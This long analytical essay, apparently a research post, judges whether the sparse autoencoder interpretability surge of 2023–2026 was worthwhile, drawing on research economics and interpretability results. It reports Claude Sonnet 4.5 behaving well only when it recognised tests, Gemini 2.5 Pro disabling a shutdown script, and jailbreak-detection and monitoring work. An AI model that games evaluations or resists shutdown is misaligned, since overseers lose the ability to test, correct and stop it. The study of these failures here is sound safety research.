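One reply was that this conclusion depends on every path having the same length. If the time each leader needs is instead random and memoryless, with an average of 30 years, ten leaders working separately should produce the first success in 3 years on average, as fast as if they had combined perfectly on one project. Another commenter thought a direction might need some minimum time but still benefit from parallel attempts. If each leader needs at least 10 years plus a random further time averaging 20, ten leaders would expect to wait 12 years for the first success. Soares accepts that real paths differ in length and that more people help somewhat, so the disagreement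 is mostly about how short the shortest paths are.

Others replied that most directions probably lead nowhere, so adding people makes it more likely that someone is on a good one, and that even failed attempts show later researchers where not to look. These arguments support spreading people out, but they don't help to justify a surge that sends many people down the same path. For such a surge, the relevant part of Soares's claim is the factor of two. If it took 20 people to progress twice as fast as one person in the same direction, γ would be about 0.23, near the economists' average. However, the 20 is an assumption, and Soares's factor is an impression, not a measurement.

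### Races in structural biology

The economists Hill and Stein have some of the best evidence on how competition affects research. They studied structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database records dates and objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. For 20,434 structures, Hill and Stein used facts that scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often others would cite the work. They called this prediction the structure's potential.

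Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months faster, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Perhaps important proteins are simply harder to model. To check, Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups, publicly funded scientists whose mission is to cover many kinds of protein. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to race, but a difficult protein should be just as difficult for them. Leaving out the controls, the comparison was

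Y = a + bP + cN + d(P × N)

where Y is time or quality, P is potential, and N is 1 for ordinary laboratories and 0 for structural-genomics groups. The term d measures how much more Y changes with potential in the ordinary laboratories, where competition is stronger. For time, d was −0.0112 years per point of potential. The high- and low-potential structures were 32 points apart, so competition shortened the work by 0.36 years, or just over four months. This is 20% of the usual 1.8 years. For quality, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations.

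The structural-genomics groups finished over a year faster on average, largely because they seldom waited to write a paper, so comparing averages would have been misleading about the effect of competition. That effect appears only in how each group's speed changed with potential.

Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was very likely and others that it was very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other sciences gave similar answers about speed.

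Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but an improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. They usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning, at about $120,000 a structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeats were meant to improve on earlier work.

Whether racing saved time depends on what the structure was for. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, and in that case racing saved four months. Drug design needs more detail, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed a suggested threshold for resolution. If rushing caused a structure to miss that threshold, it arrived four months sooner, but one detailed enough for drug design may not have followed until years later.

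These figures do not give a value for γ, because Hill and Stein measured how competition changed the pace of a team's work after it had collected its data, not how the number of teams affected the date of the first success. They also note that rushing should do less harm where quality comes from chance breakthroughs than where it comes from steady effort. Duplicated work has some value too, since it often produces a second result to compare with the first. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

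### Open and closed contests

Alignment researchers often share early results online, which spreads good ideas quickly but also encourages copying. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this trade-off in a two-week programming contest to improve an algorithm for analysing genetic data. They randomly assigned 733 people to three groups. In the open group, everybody could see and reuse each solution as soon as someone submitted it. In the closed group, solutions stayed hidden until the end. The third group worked under a mix of the two rules.

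| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced effort. Fewer people in the open group took part, and those who reported their hours averaged 10, compared with 14 in the closed group. They also explored less and tended to gather around approaches that were already scoring well. Even so, they produced the best solution with less than a third of the submissions. The gain was limited to the top scores, and the median score was slightly lower in the open group (11) than in the closed one (13).

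Boudreau and Lakhani ran each rule only once and warn that the higher scores may not generalise. Wu and colleagues suggest that openness did better because the problem was fairly simple, and that a complex problem might give the opposite result because early success predicts less well what will eventually work. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research on innovation policy, recommends early sharing when an effective solution already exists and later sharing when none does, as is the case for many alignment questions. The contest also scored solutions automatically, so participants knew at once which to copy, whereas people in an alignment surge often have to copy whatever looks promising.

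Copying can also make a result look more settled than it is. Wu and colleagues describe a study that compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large automated experiment. Claims were much less likely to replicate if they came from communities in which a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers. Those scientists shared methods, background reading and expectations, so their papers were not independent tests. Teams in a surge may likewise add little to one another's evidence if they share software.

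### Building a comparison for alignment

To estimate the time a surge saved, an evaluator needs similar questions that fewer people worked on. The simplest design is to pair each crowded question with an uncrowded one, much as Jin and colleagues matched prizewinning topics with others, and record how long each took to settle. The evaluator must include questions that nobody has settled. Suppose researchers settled four out of ten uncrowded questions after 1, 2, 2 and 3 years, and the other six are still open after 4 years. The settled questions took an average of 2 years, but across all ten, 32 years of work produced four answers, or one every 8 years.

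Crowds enter different research directions at different times, and a staggered-entry comparison uses those differences to estimate a crowd's effect. The evaluator compares how many questions are settled per year in a direction before and after its crowd arrives, then subtracts the change over the same period in directions without a crowd yet. If one direction went from two settled questions a year to six while the others went from two to three, the crowd's estimated effect is three more a year. People often rush in after a breakthrough that would have sped up the direction anyway, so the estimate may be too high. Arrival dates that depend on something unrelated, such as when a funder's budget year begins, give a fairer test.

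When no single direction is a good match, the evaluator can build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of directions that together resemble the crowded one before its surge. Suppose direction A settled 2 questions one year and 3 the next. Direction B settled 1 and then 2, and direction C settled 3 and then 4, so an equal mixture of B and C matches A exactly. If A then settles 7 questions while B settles 2 and C settles 4, the mixture predicts 3 for A, and the evaluator credits the surge with the other 4. But a two-year match could easily be a coincidence, and few alignment directions have a much longer record. The estimate is also too high if the surge drew people away from B and C.

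All three designs need more cases than alignment has. Under the race model, an evaluator would need about 33 settled questions in each group for a good chance of detecting a twofold difference in speed. With five in each, an apparent doubling would be compatible with anything from a slowdown of about 40% to a sevenfold speed-up. Hill and Stein had thousands of comparable structures, each with a date and a quality score. Alignment has few research agendas, mostly too broad for one finding to settle, and researchers rarely record when they began work on a question. The SAE surge took about two years to reach widely discussed negative results, but it is only one case.

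AI agents make it possible to repeat the same research race many times. In Schmidgall and Moor's *AgentRxiv* (2025), one automated laboratory wrote 40 papers on ways to improve a model's score on a mathematics test, and raised the score from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three laboratories working in parallel and sharing their papers progressed faster in elapsed time and reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers for an additional 1.6 points.

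Other experiments are more favourable to parallel work. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), agents that periodically split into separate branches and continued from the best one did better than agents on a single long run, across 13 research and engineering tasks with equal computing power. Single runs tended to get stuck, so starting again in several places helped more than running longer. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), four agents wrote fast programs for AI chips. Sharing experience improved the result in five of seven comparisons, and also giving the agents different research roles produced the best result in all seven. A surge might likewise have less overlap if its organisers divided up the work.

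The method also works on alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents train small models to avoid failures such as deceiving users and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from experienced human researchers, though the comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas. An evaluator could run the same set-up thirty times with four agents and thirty times with twenty, and estimate γ directly. The estimate would apply only to questions with a clear score, and copies of one model probably duplicate each other's work more than people do.

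### Defining "decisive" before looking

An evaluator who chooses afterwards which event counts as decisive can make a surge look fast or slow. Suppose a crowded direction produces a negative result on a small model after 9 months and confirms it on a large model after 18, and its main funder withdraws after 30. A similar direction with few people reaches its own confirmation after 24 months. If the evaluator compares confirmations, the surge saved 6 months. A supporter could count from the 9-month result instead and claim that it saved 15, and a critic could use the funder's withdrawal and claim that the surge was 6 months slower.

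Crowds also produce false alarms faster. If each team has a 5% chance per year of a result that looks decisive but is wrong, four teams have an 18% chance of at least one within a year, and twenty have a 63% chance. An evaluator who measures the time to the first striking result will therefore overestimate how much time large groups save. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem, because each winning method had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates its quality. They also tested the winners on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and made the agents write a fixed description of every method before learning its score.

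For an alignment direction, the definition of a decisive result should name the test, the simpler method to beat and the margin that would justify more investment. It should also require confirmation from a team that uses its own code and data. Ideally someone writes the definition when the surge begins. If nobody did, people who don't know how long each direction took can still write it and apply it to the papers with the dates removed.

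## The sparse autoencoder surge, judged by each method

The SAE surge began without agreement on what would count as a decisive result, so an evaluator has to work out from its history which findings mattered and when they came.

### From toy models to a change of priorities

In 2022 Anthropic was trying to make neurons easier to read by changing how they respond to their inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity*, its October 2023 paper, left the network unchanged and trained an SAE to read it instead. The network was a toy with 512 neurons, but many items in the SAE's dictionary seemed to have clear meanings. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had reported similar results on small language models a month earlier.

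Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4 in June. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models. The method still worked on large models, and, according to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Then the dictionaries began to look less trustworthy. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

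The negative result that attracted most attention came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to be useful for ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activity at some point in the network, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few dictionary items should be more likely to detect the relevant concept instead.

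The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, using activity from one layer of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. It then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Some test examples were harmless but could mislead the probes, such as a request to repeat a harmful-looking text in capital letters.

The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single SAE item could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 items fitted the training examples and did well on similar ones, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's copy of the model's activity, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original.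 This suggests that the SAE's copy had lost some of the information the task needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team then removed these differences, which might otherwise have misled the linear probes. The team thought it could have found them without SAEs given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods could do this about as well.

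Smith and colleagues at DeepMind would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues had also reported negative results on other kinds of probing, and two other groups had reported them on steering and unlearning. The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team described a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It contrasts ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model completely, with pragmatic interpretability. In the pragmatic approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, find a practical task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

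*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) then tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only about 9% of the features.

A dictionary can copy the data perfectly and still contain none of the true features. Suppose the data describe red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and the true features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are four perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary of these four features copies a red square by activating "red" and "square" at strength 1 each, so the sparsity penalty is 2α. A dictionary with one item of length 1 for each coloured shape activates a single item at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41α. Both copies are perfect, so training favours the dictionary of coloured shapes, which has the lower penalty.

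In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that uses ordinary language in place of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity, h, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone, giving ĥ. Training makes the average of

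‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. An SAE's training includes the same copying error, but here the information has to pass through text instead of a sparse list. Nothing in this formula requires the text to make sense, so the researchers first train both copies on written summaries, and then penalise the describing copy for drifting too far.

These natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentioned, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. The NLAs'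 copies explain 60% to 80% of the variance, but SAEs had recovered few true features at 71%, so a good copying score doesn't show that NLAs are accurate either.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced new priorities of its own. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly sought a full account of models' mechanisms, which proved difficult. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of the reasons had little to do with SAEs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also increasingly had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour.

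### What audits and monitors relied on

If the surge was valuable because it contributed to safety tools, those tools should have needed its results. The table covers five cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Task | What did most of the work | Contribution of SAE research |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A steering vector | SAEs did no better |
| Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 | NLAs | Related tools helped to check findings |
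| Monitoring models in use at Anthropic | Tools that translate activity into text | Ideas and trained staff, hard to measure |
| Detecting harmful requests in DeepMind's experiment | Linear probes | Found flaws in the training data |
| Extracting a hidden goal from a deliberately misaligned model | SAEs, among other methods | Direct |

The Sonnet case is the most awkward for SAEs. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. This evaluation awareness made the tests useless as a measure of alignment. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time.

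The vector may also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely. It also admits that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. A vector made from two prompts needs no dictionary, so by the removal test SAEs contributed almost nothing to the method.

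It is harder to judge how much NLAs owe to SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a combination of two lines of work. SAEs can find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, but can express what they find only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed dictionary. Other researchers had trained models to answer questions about internal activity in plain language, but the training relied on examples with known answers, which limited what the models could learn. NLAs take unsupervised discovery from the first approach and readable text from the second. However, autoencoders are much older than SAEs, and somebody could have thought of putting text in the middle of one without SAEs. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, which suggests that Anthropic's work brought NLAs forward by months at most. This doesn't show whether either version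 would have appeared so soon without SAEs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also relied directly on some earlier work with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had used transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before beginning the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this analysis on a newer model with NLAs. They edited the description to replace rabbits with mice, turned the change into a steering vector, and altered the rhyme about half the time. They also checked some of their audit findings with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features that transcoders find affect one another. Without the earlier work, they would have had one fewer known result to test NLAs against and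 one fewer way to check their findings.

SAE research may have contributed more by training researchers. At least four of the NLA paper's authors (Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Adam Pearce) had worked on the 2025 study, and Subhash Kantamneni, one of its three lead authors, had led the negative work on SAE probes. Google DeepMind thinks the Sonnet project suited interpretability researchers because they had learned to work with a model's internal activity. But they could have learned much of this by studying probes or individual neurons, so SAE research deserves credit only for the training that such work would not have provided.

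Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate model activity into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Other recent tools also do without a learned dictionary. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a model layer with a single linear map. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits SAEs and attribution graphs with teaching the company "a great deal", but adds that their output is still complex. That contribution is believable, but an outsider can't measure it.

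### Whether better tests would have been quicker

The DeepMind team's negative result came about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The surge took 26 months to reach the decisive event if that was the team's wider change of approach, or 38 months if it was Anthropic's change of priorities.

Google DeepMind believes its progress was much slower than it could have been. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. It improved these scores, but a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, though it would have been impressive, and nobody could tell what a smaller error implied about what an SAE could do. The team says it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any given activation. It learned far more when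 it compared them with other methods on practical tasks.

People had already pointed out the need for such tasks. Google DeepMind thanks several of them, including Stephen Casper, who had also published predictions about SAEs in advance.

Some of the work had to happen in order, however. DeepMind's test used a capable open model and a good set of SAEs for it, which Gemma Scope supplied only in the summer of 2024, so the same test could have come at most about eight months earlier. A cruder test on a smaller model could have come sooner, but supporters might reasonably have blamed a negative result on immature SAEs. When Smith and colleagues got disappointing first results, they themselves suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat data, and they trained new ones to make the comparison fairer.

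Suppose that from October 2023 four groups of three people had each spent six months building SAEs, three months testing them on a practical task, and three months repeating the test with improved versions. They would have finished in October 2024, five months before DeepMind's result, after 12 researcher-years of work. The labor used in the real surge is hard to estimate. If it had the 50 to 100 full-time people that the catalogue of the field estimates for a later period, it used about 70 to 140 researcher-years in 17 months. Staffing was probably lower at the start, and much of that work produced tools and discoveries as well as an answer. Even so, there would still be a difference if these estimates were considerably wrong.

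One group would probably not have been enough. Smith and colleagues write that no individual negative result should change anyone's mind very much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. They were persuaded because several groups had tried different tasks and found much the same thing. This supports having several teams, but four or five would be enough. Under the race model, a large group gets credit for speed only if all its teams are trying to answer the same question, and a team that worked only on improving copying scores was not testing whether SAEs were useful.

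This judgement is easier to make in hindsight, and Google DeepMind's account comes from people who were recommending practical tasks when they wrote it, so they have an interest in finding that such tasks would have helped. They also report the contrary experience of a colleague, Jack Lindsey, who finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His team began the Sonnet work by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use. Google DeepMind now aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, a rule so strict that it might have ended SAE research before anyone had trained a good SAE.

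### What the neglected directions yielded

To estimate the opportunity cost, an evaluator has to know which research directions had too few people in 2024. The field's 2025 catalogue listed far more papers on sparse coding than on steering or monitoring, but it covers the year to November 2025, when the negative results had already begun to appear. Where people went after SAEs, and what they found there, is better evidence about 2024.

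The DeepMind team planned to compare models before and after training, to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and to interpret models that reason at length. It also used simpler methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team found confusion in the model's written reasoning about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the instructions said more clearly that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. In another project, two researchers the team supervised prevented a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example. They did this by removing the matching directions from the model's activity, without changing the data.

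These results are useful, but much of this work was impossible in 2024. Google DeepMind says that researchers had discussed evaluation awareness for years but had observed only minor cases before 2025. Extra people working on steering vectors in 2024 could not have fixed a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not exist yet. At most, they could have understood the method better and had it ready to use, and the version that worked was already simple.

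Linear probes are a stronger example of a real loss. The method was old, and suitable models and datasets of harmful requests were available well before the surge ended. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and expected them to provide monitoring for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute. A year's delay in such monitors would be a real loss, but nobody has shown that the surge caused one, and companies may have been using probes privately.

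A third candidate, the study of individual neurons, has become more interesting since October 2026. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped establish this view, now argues that the field misread the evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He says it detects a pointed, V-like shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

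In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he puts the figure at roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning.

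If Cammarata is right, the surge's greatest opportunity cost may have been three years in which few people tried to read neurons directly. But he used AI tools far better than those of 2023, so the same effort then would have achieved less. His audit is also preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

The amount of displacement is unknown. It is clearest for the DeepMind team, whose members were already working on interpretability and would presumably have continued. The team's negative results have eight authors, and if each spent two-thirds of 2024 on SAEs, the total is about five researcher-years. For everyone else, an evaluator would have to know what they did before and what they would have chosen instead, and neither is in the catalogue's headcount. If between a quarter and three-quarters of its 50 to 100 people would otherwise have worked on other alignment problems, the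 surge displaced roughly 12 to 75 researcher-years annually, a range too wide to support a verdict.

Even people who argue that SAEs received too much investment are unsure about crowding more broadly. Google DeepMind calls it a fair objection that ambitious reverse-engineering was never overcrowded, and says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether this is true.

### The case for the surge

Most of the negative results came from tasks in which researchers already knew what they were looking for. Someone with thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them, so it is not surprising that the probe beats a tool trained without labels. SAEs were meant to find concepts that nobody has labelled because nobody has thought of them, and a defender can fairly say that these tasks did not test that use. Smith and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by testing on unfamiliar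 examples, where they expected SAEs to do better, but the harmful-intent task still began with a known concept.

SAEs have a better record on discovery. Researchers using SAEs to study false answers came across dictionary items that respond to people and things the model knows facts about, and others that respond to those it doesn't. Steering with these items made the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline simple questions it could have answered. Google DeepMind, which supervised the project, calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" and also credits them and related methods with extracting a hidden goal and discovering planning. It still recommends a purpose-built dataset once the researcher knows what to study.

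Researchers were still using SAEs in 2026. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a group from its fellowship programme describes them as "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that works on averages over a whole turn of conversation. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring models' internal activity, added more SAEs the same month. Continued use shows that people find SAEs useful, but it doesn't show that the surge was worthwhile. Neuronpedia's later releases that year concentrated on other tools, and in November it added 8.6 million ordinary neurons.

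NLAs have not made SAEs redundant. An NLA can fluently describe something that isn't there, so researchers need other methods to check it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call NLAs a complement to existing techniques. An SAE's fixed dictionary has gaps, but an SAE can't invent details such as a historical king.

The argument for ambitious interpretability is that someone who completely understood a model might notice a danger nobody had imagined, whereas a researcher who trains a probe for deception learns only about the kind of deception in the examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the "tantalizing possibility" of succeeding at interpretability before models become overwhelmingly powerful. If that possibility was real, a small increase in the chance of success could justify many researcher-years, even if most of them produced nothing an audit could use.

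A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their practical effects. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity may produce the largest discoveries, and reports that its team disagrees about how much curiosity-driven work to support. But it thinks that because researchers enjoy such work, more of them do it than its value justifies, and that someone choosing a project now will usually do more good with a practical one. It also points to a specific obstacle, the significant copying error that SAEs leave. This error shows no sign of disappearing, and larger dictionaries find concepts that smaller ones had left in it.

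This disagreement is partly about the margin. Google DeepMind's claim is about the value of adding one more researcher, and a field can go from having too many people on a direction to having too few. Suppose 100 people work on SAEs and output grows with the logarithm of their number. If 50 of them leave, SAE research loses about 15% of its output, and those 50 people may well do more good elsewhere. If 95 leave, it loses about 65%. Both of the leading company teams now concentrate on nearer-term work, so the field may have overcorrected.

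Cammarata's findings give that worry some support, because he thinks a complete understanding of models may be much more achievable than researchers had feared. But they are an odd defence of the SAE surge, because if neurons are already readable, the people who gave up on ambitious interpretability were wrong, and so were the people who thought it needed SAEs. Nanda's reply, which applies to either approach, is that understanding most neurons one at a time doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with others.

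### The verdicts

Judged by reliance, the surge was larger than its contribution to working safety tools justifies. Most of the audits and monitors described above could have existed without SAEs, though some ideas, checks and training would have been lost. Auditing for hidden goals is the main exception. The judgment would be more favorable if companies' private work depended on SAEs more than their publications suggest.

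The timing test supports doing SAE research more than it supports a surge of that size. The research produced a usable negative answer within a year and a half, which is quick, and this freed experienced people for other work. But a few groups with practical tests could probably have reached that answer at least as soon with a fraction of the effort.

The opportunity cost remains unsettled. More people probably should have worked on probes in 2024, and possibly on neurons, but some of the best later work could not have started until better models existed. An evaluator can't say whether alignment research as a whole lost or gained without knowing how many of the surge's researchers would otherwise have done other alignment research.

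The methods disagree most about the negative results. Tracing reliance gives these results hardly any credit because they are rarely cited, but on the timing test they are the surge's most valuable product. The methods also differ on the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering. If that succeeds in 2030 using dictionaries descended from SAEs, the reliance verdict will reverse. The timing verdict will also change, because the negative results of 2025 will turn out to have been a false alarm. If it succeeds by reading neurons directly, the surge's opportunity cost will look much higher.

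There is more agreement on the choice of baseline. The surge may well have been worthwhile compared with no SAE research at all, since a few researchers would still have been needed to make the discoveries and run the tests. But it looks too large, on both reliance and timing, compared with a smaller surge that had practical tests from the start. The evidence on neglected directions does not contradict this.

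## A disappointing result and a bad decision are different things

Some critics go beyond saying that the SAE surge was too large, and call it a mistake. The argument usually takes this form:

- The surge produced no method that many people use.
- Simpler methods did the work people had hoped it would do.
- Therefore the surge was a mistake.

The claim about use is roughly right for audits and monitors, although some researchers still use SAEs to look for concepts nobody has thought of. But the number of users is a poor measure of value. A method that one team uses once to find a hidden goal in a model before release could be worth more than one that a thousand people use for convenience. A surge can also produce findings, trained researchers and negative results.

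The claim about simpler methods holds for tasks where researchers already knew what to look for, such as detecting harmful requests. The DeepMind team's comparison of linear probes with SAEs showed how well the probes detected these requests, so part of the evidence for simpler methods came from the surge. This only partly defends the surge, because somebody could have tested probes on the same requests without training an SAE.

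Even if both claims were entirely true, they would not show that the surge was a mistake, because a mistake is a bad choice and the claims only describe how the surge turned out. The argument also needs the premise that people choosing a direction in 2023 had good reason to expect more from something else.

### A good bet that usually loses

Suppose a funder can support a research direction certain to yield 1 useful result, or one with a 20% chance of yielding 10 and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. The risky direction yields 0.2 × 10 = 2 results on average, so it is the better choice. Yet four times out of five, an evaluator looking back will see a funder who gave up a sure result and got nothing. If the funder makes the risky choice ten times, there is a 62% chance of beating the ten sure results, a 27% chance of equalling them and an 11% chance of getting nothing.

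The risky direction is the better bet whenever its chance of success is above 10%. The funder therefore chose well if the evidence at the time supported a chance that high, and one failure is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose we think it equally likely that this funder picks directions with a 20% chance of success or a 2% chance. After one failure, the probability that the funder picks 20% directions falls only from 50% to 45%. After ten failures in a row, it falls to 12%.

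Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, similarly accept outcomes as evidence when judging a run of decisions, and also when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders judging AI companies are often in the second position, because a company may have had private results that made a direction look better or worse than it did from outside.

*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* says that an evaluator should consider the information a decision-maker had "or failed to obtain". Information the decision-maker failed to obtain matters a great deal for a surge. Suppose a surge takes 60 researcher-years and has a 20% chance of a result worth 400 researcher-years. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 400 − 60 = 20 researcher-years. If a pilot taking 6 researcher-years could show whether the direction works, the funder could fund the surge only when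 it does, and the expected gain would rise to 0.2 × (400 − 60) − 6 = 62. Even if the pilot wrongly rejected half of the good directions, the expected gain would be 28, provided it never passed a bad one.

In this example, funding the work without a pilot is better than doing nothing but worse than testing first. The best case against the decisions behind the SAE surge is that many people skipped a similar test. Early results on small models gave them a reason to try SAEs, but they then spent a year improving SAEs without finding out whether they helped with a practical task.

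### How knowing the outcome affects the evaluator

An evaluator who knows that a direction failed will find it hard to estimate how promising it looked beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this problem. In one, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read how the event had supposedly ended, and each was given a different ending.

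Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told an outcome always gave it a higher probability than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher.

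The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1.

Learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. If hindsight doubles the funder's odds of failure from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, the apparent chance of success drops from 20% to 11%, and a clearly good bet looks barely worth taking. The real shift would probably be smaller, because the students' estimates changed most for unlikely outcomes, and this failure was likely from the start.

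FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. The successful one, by Chen and others (2021), had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failed replication also studied depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may share data.

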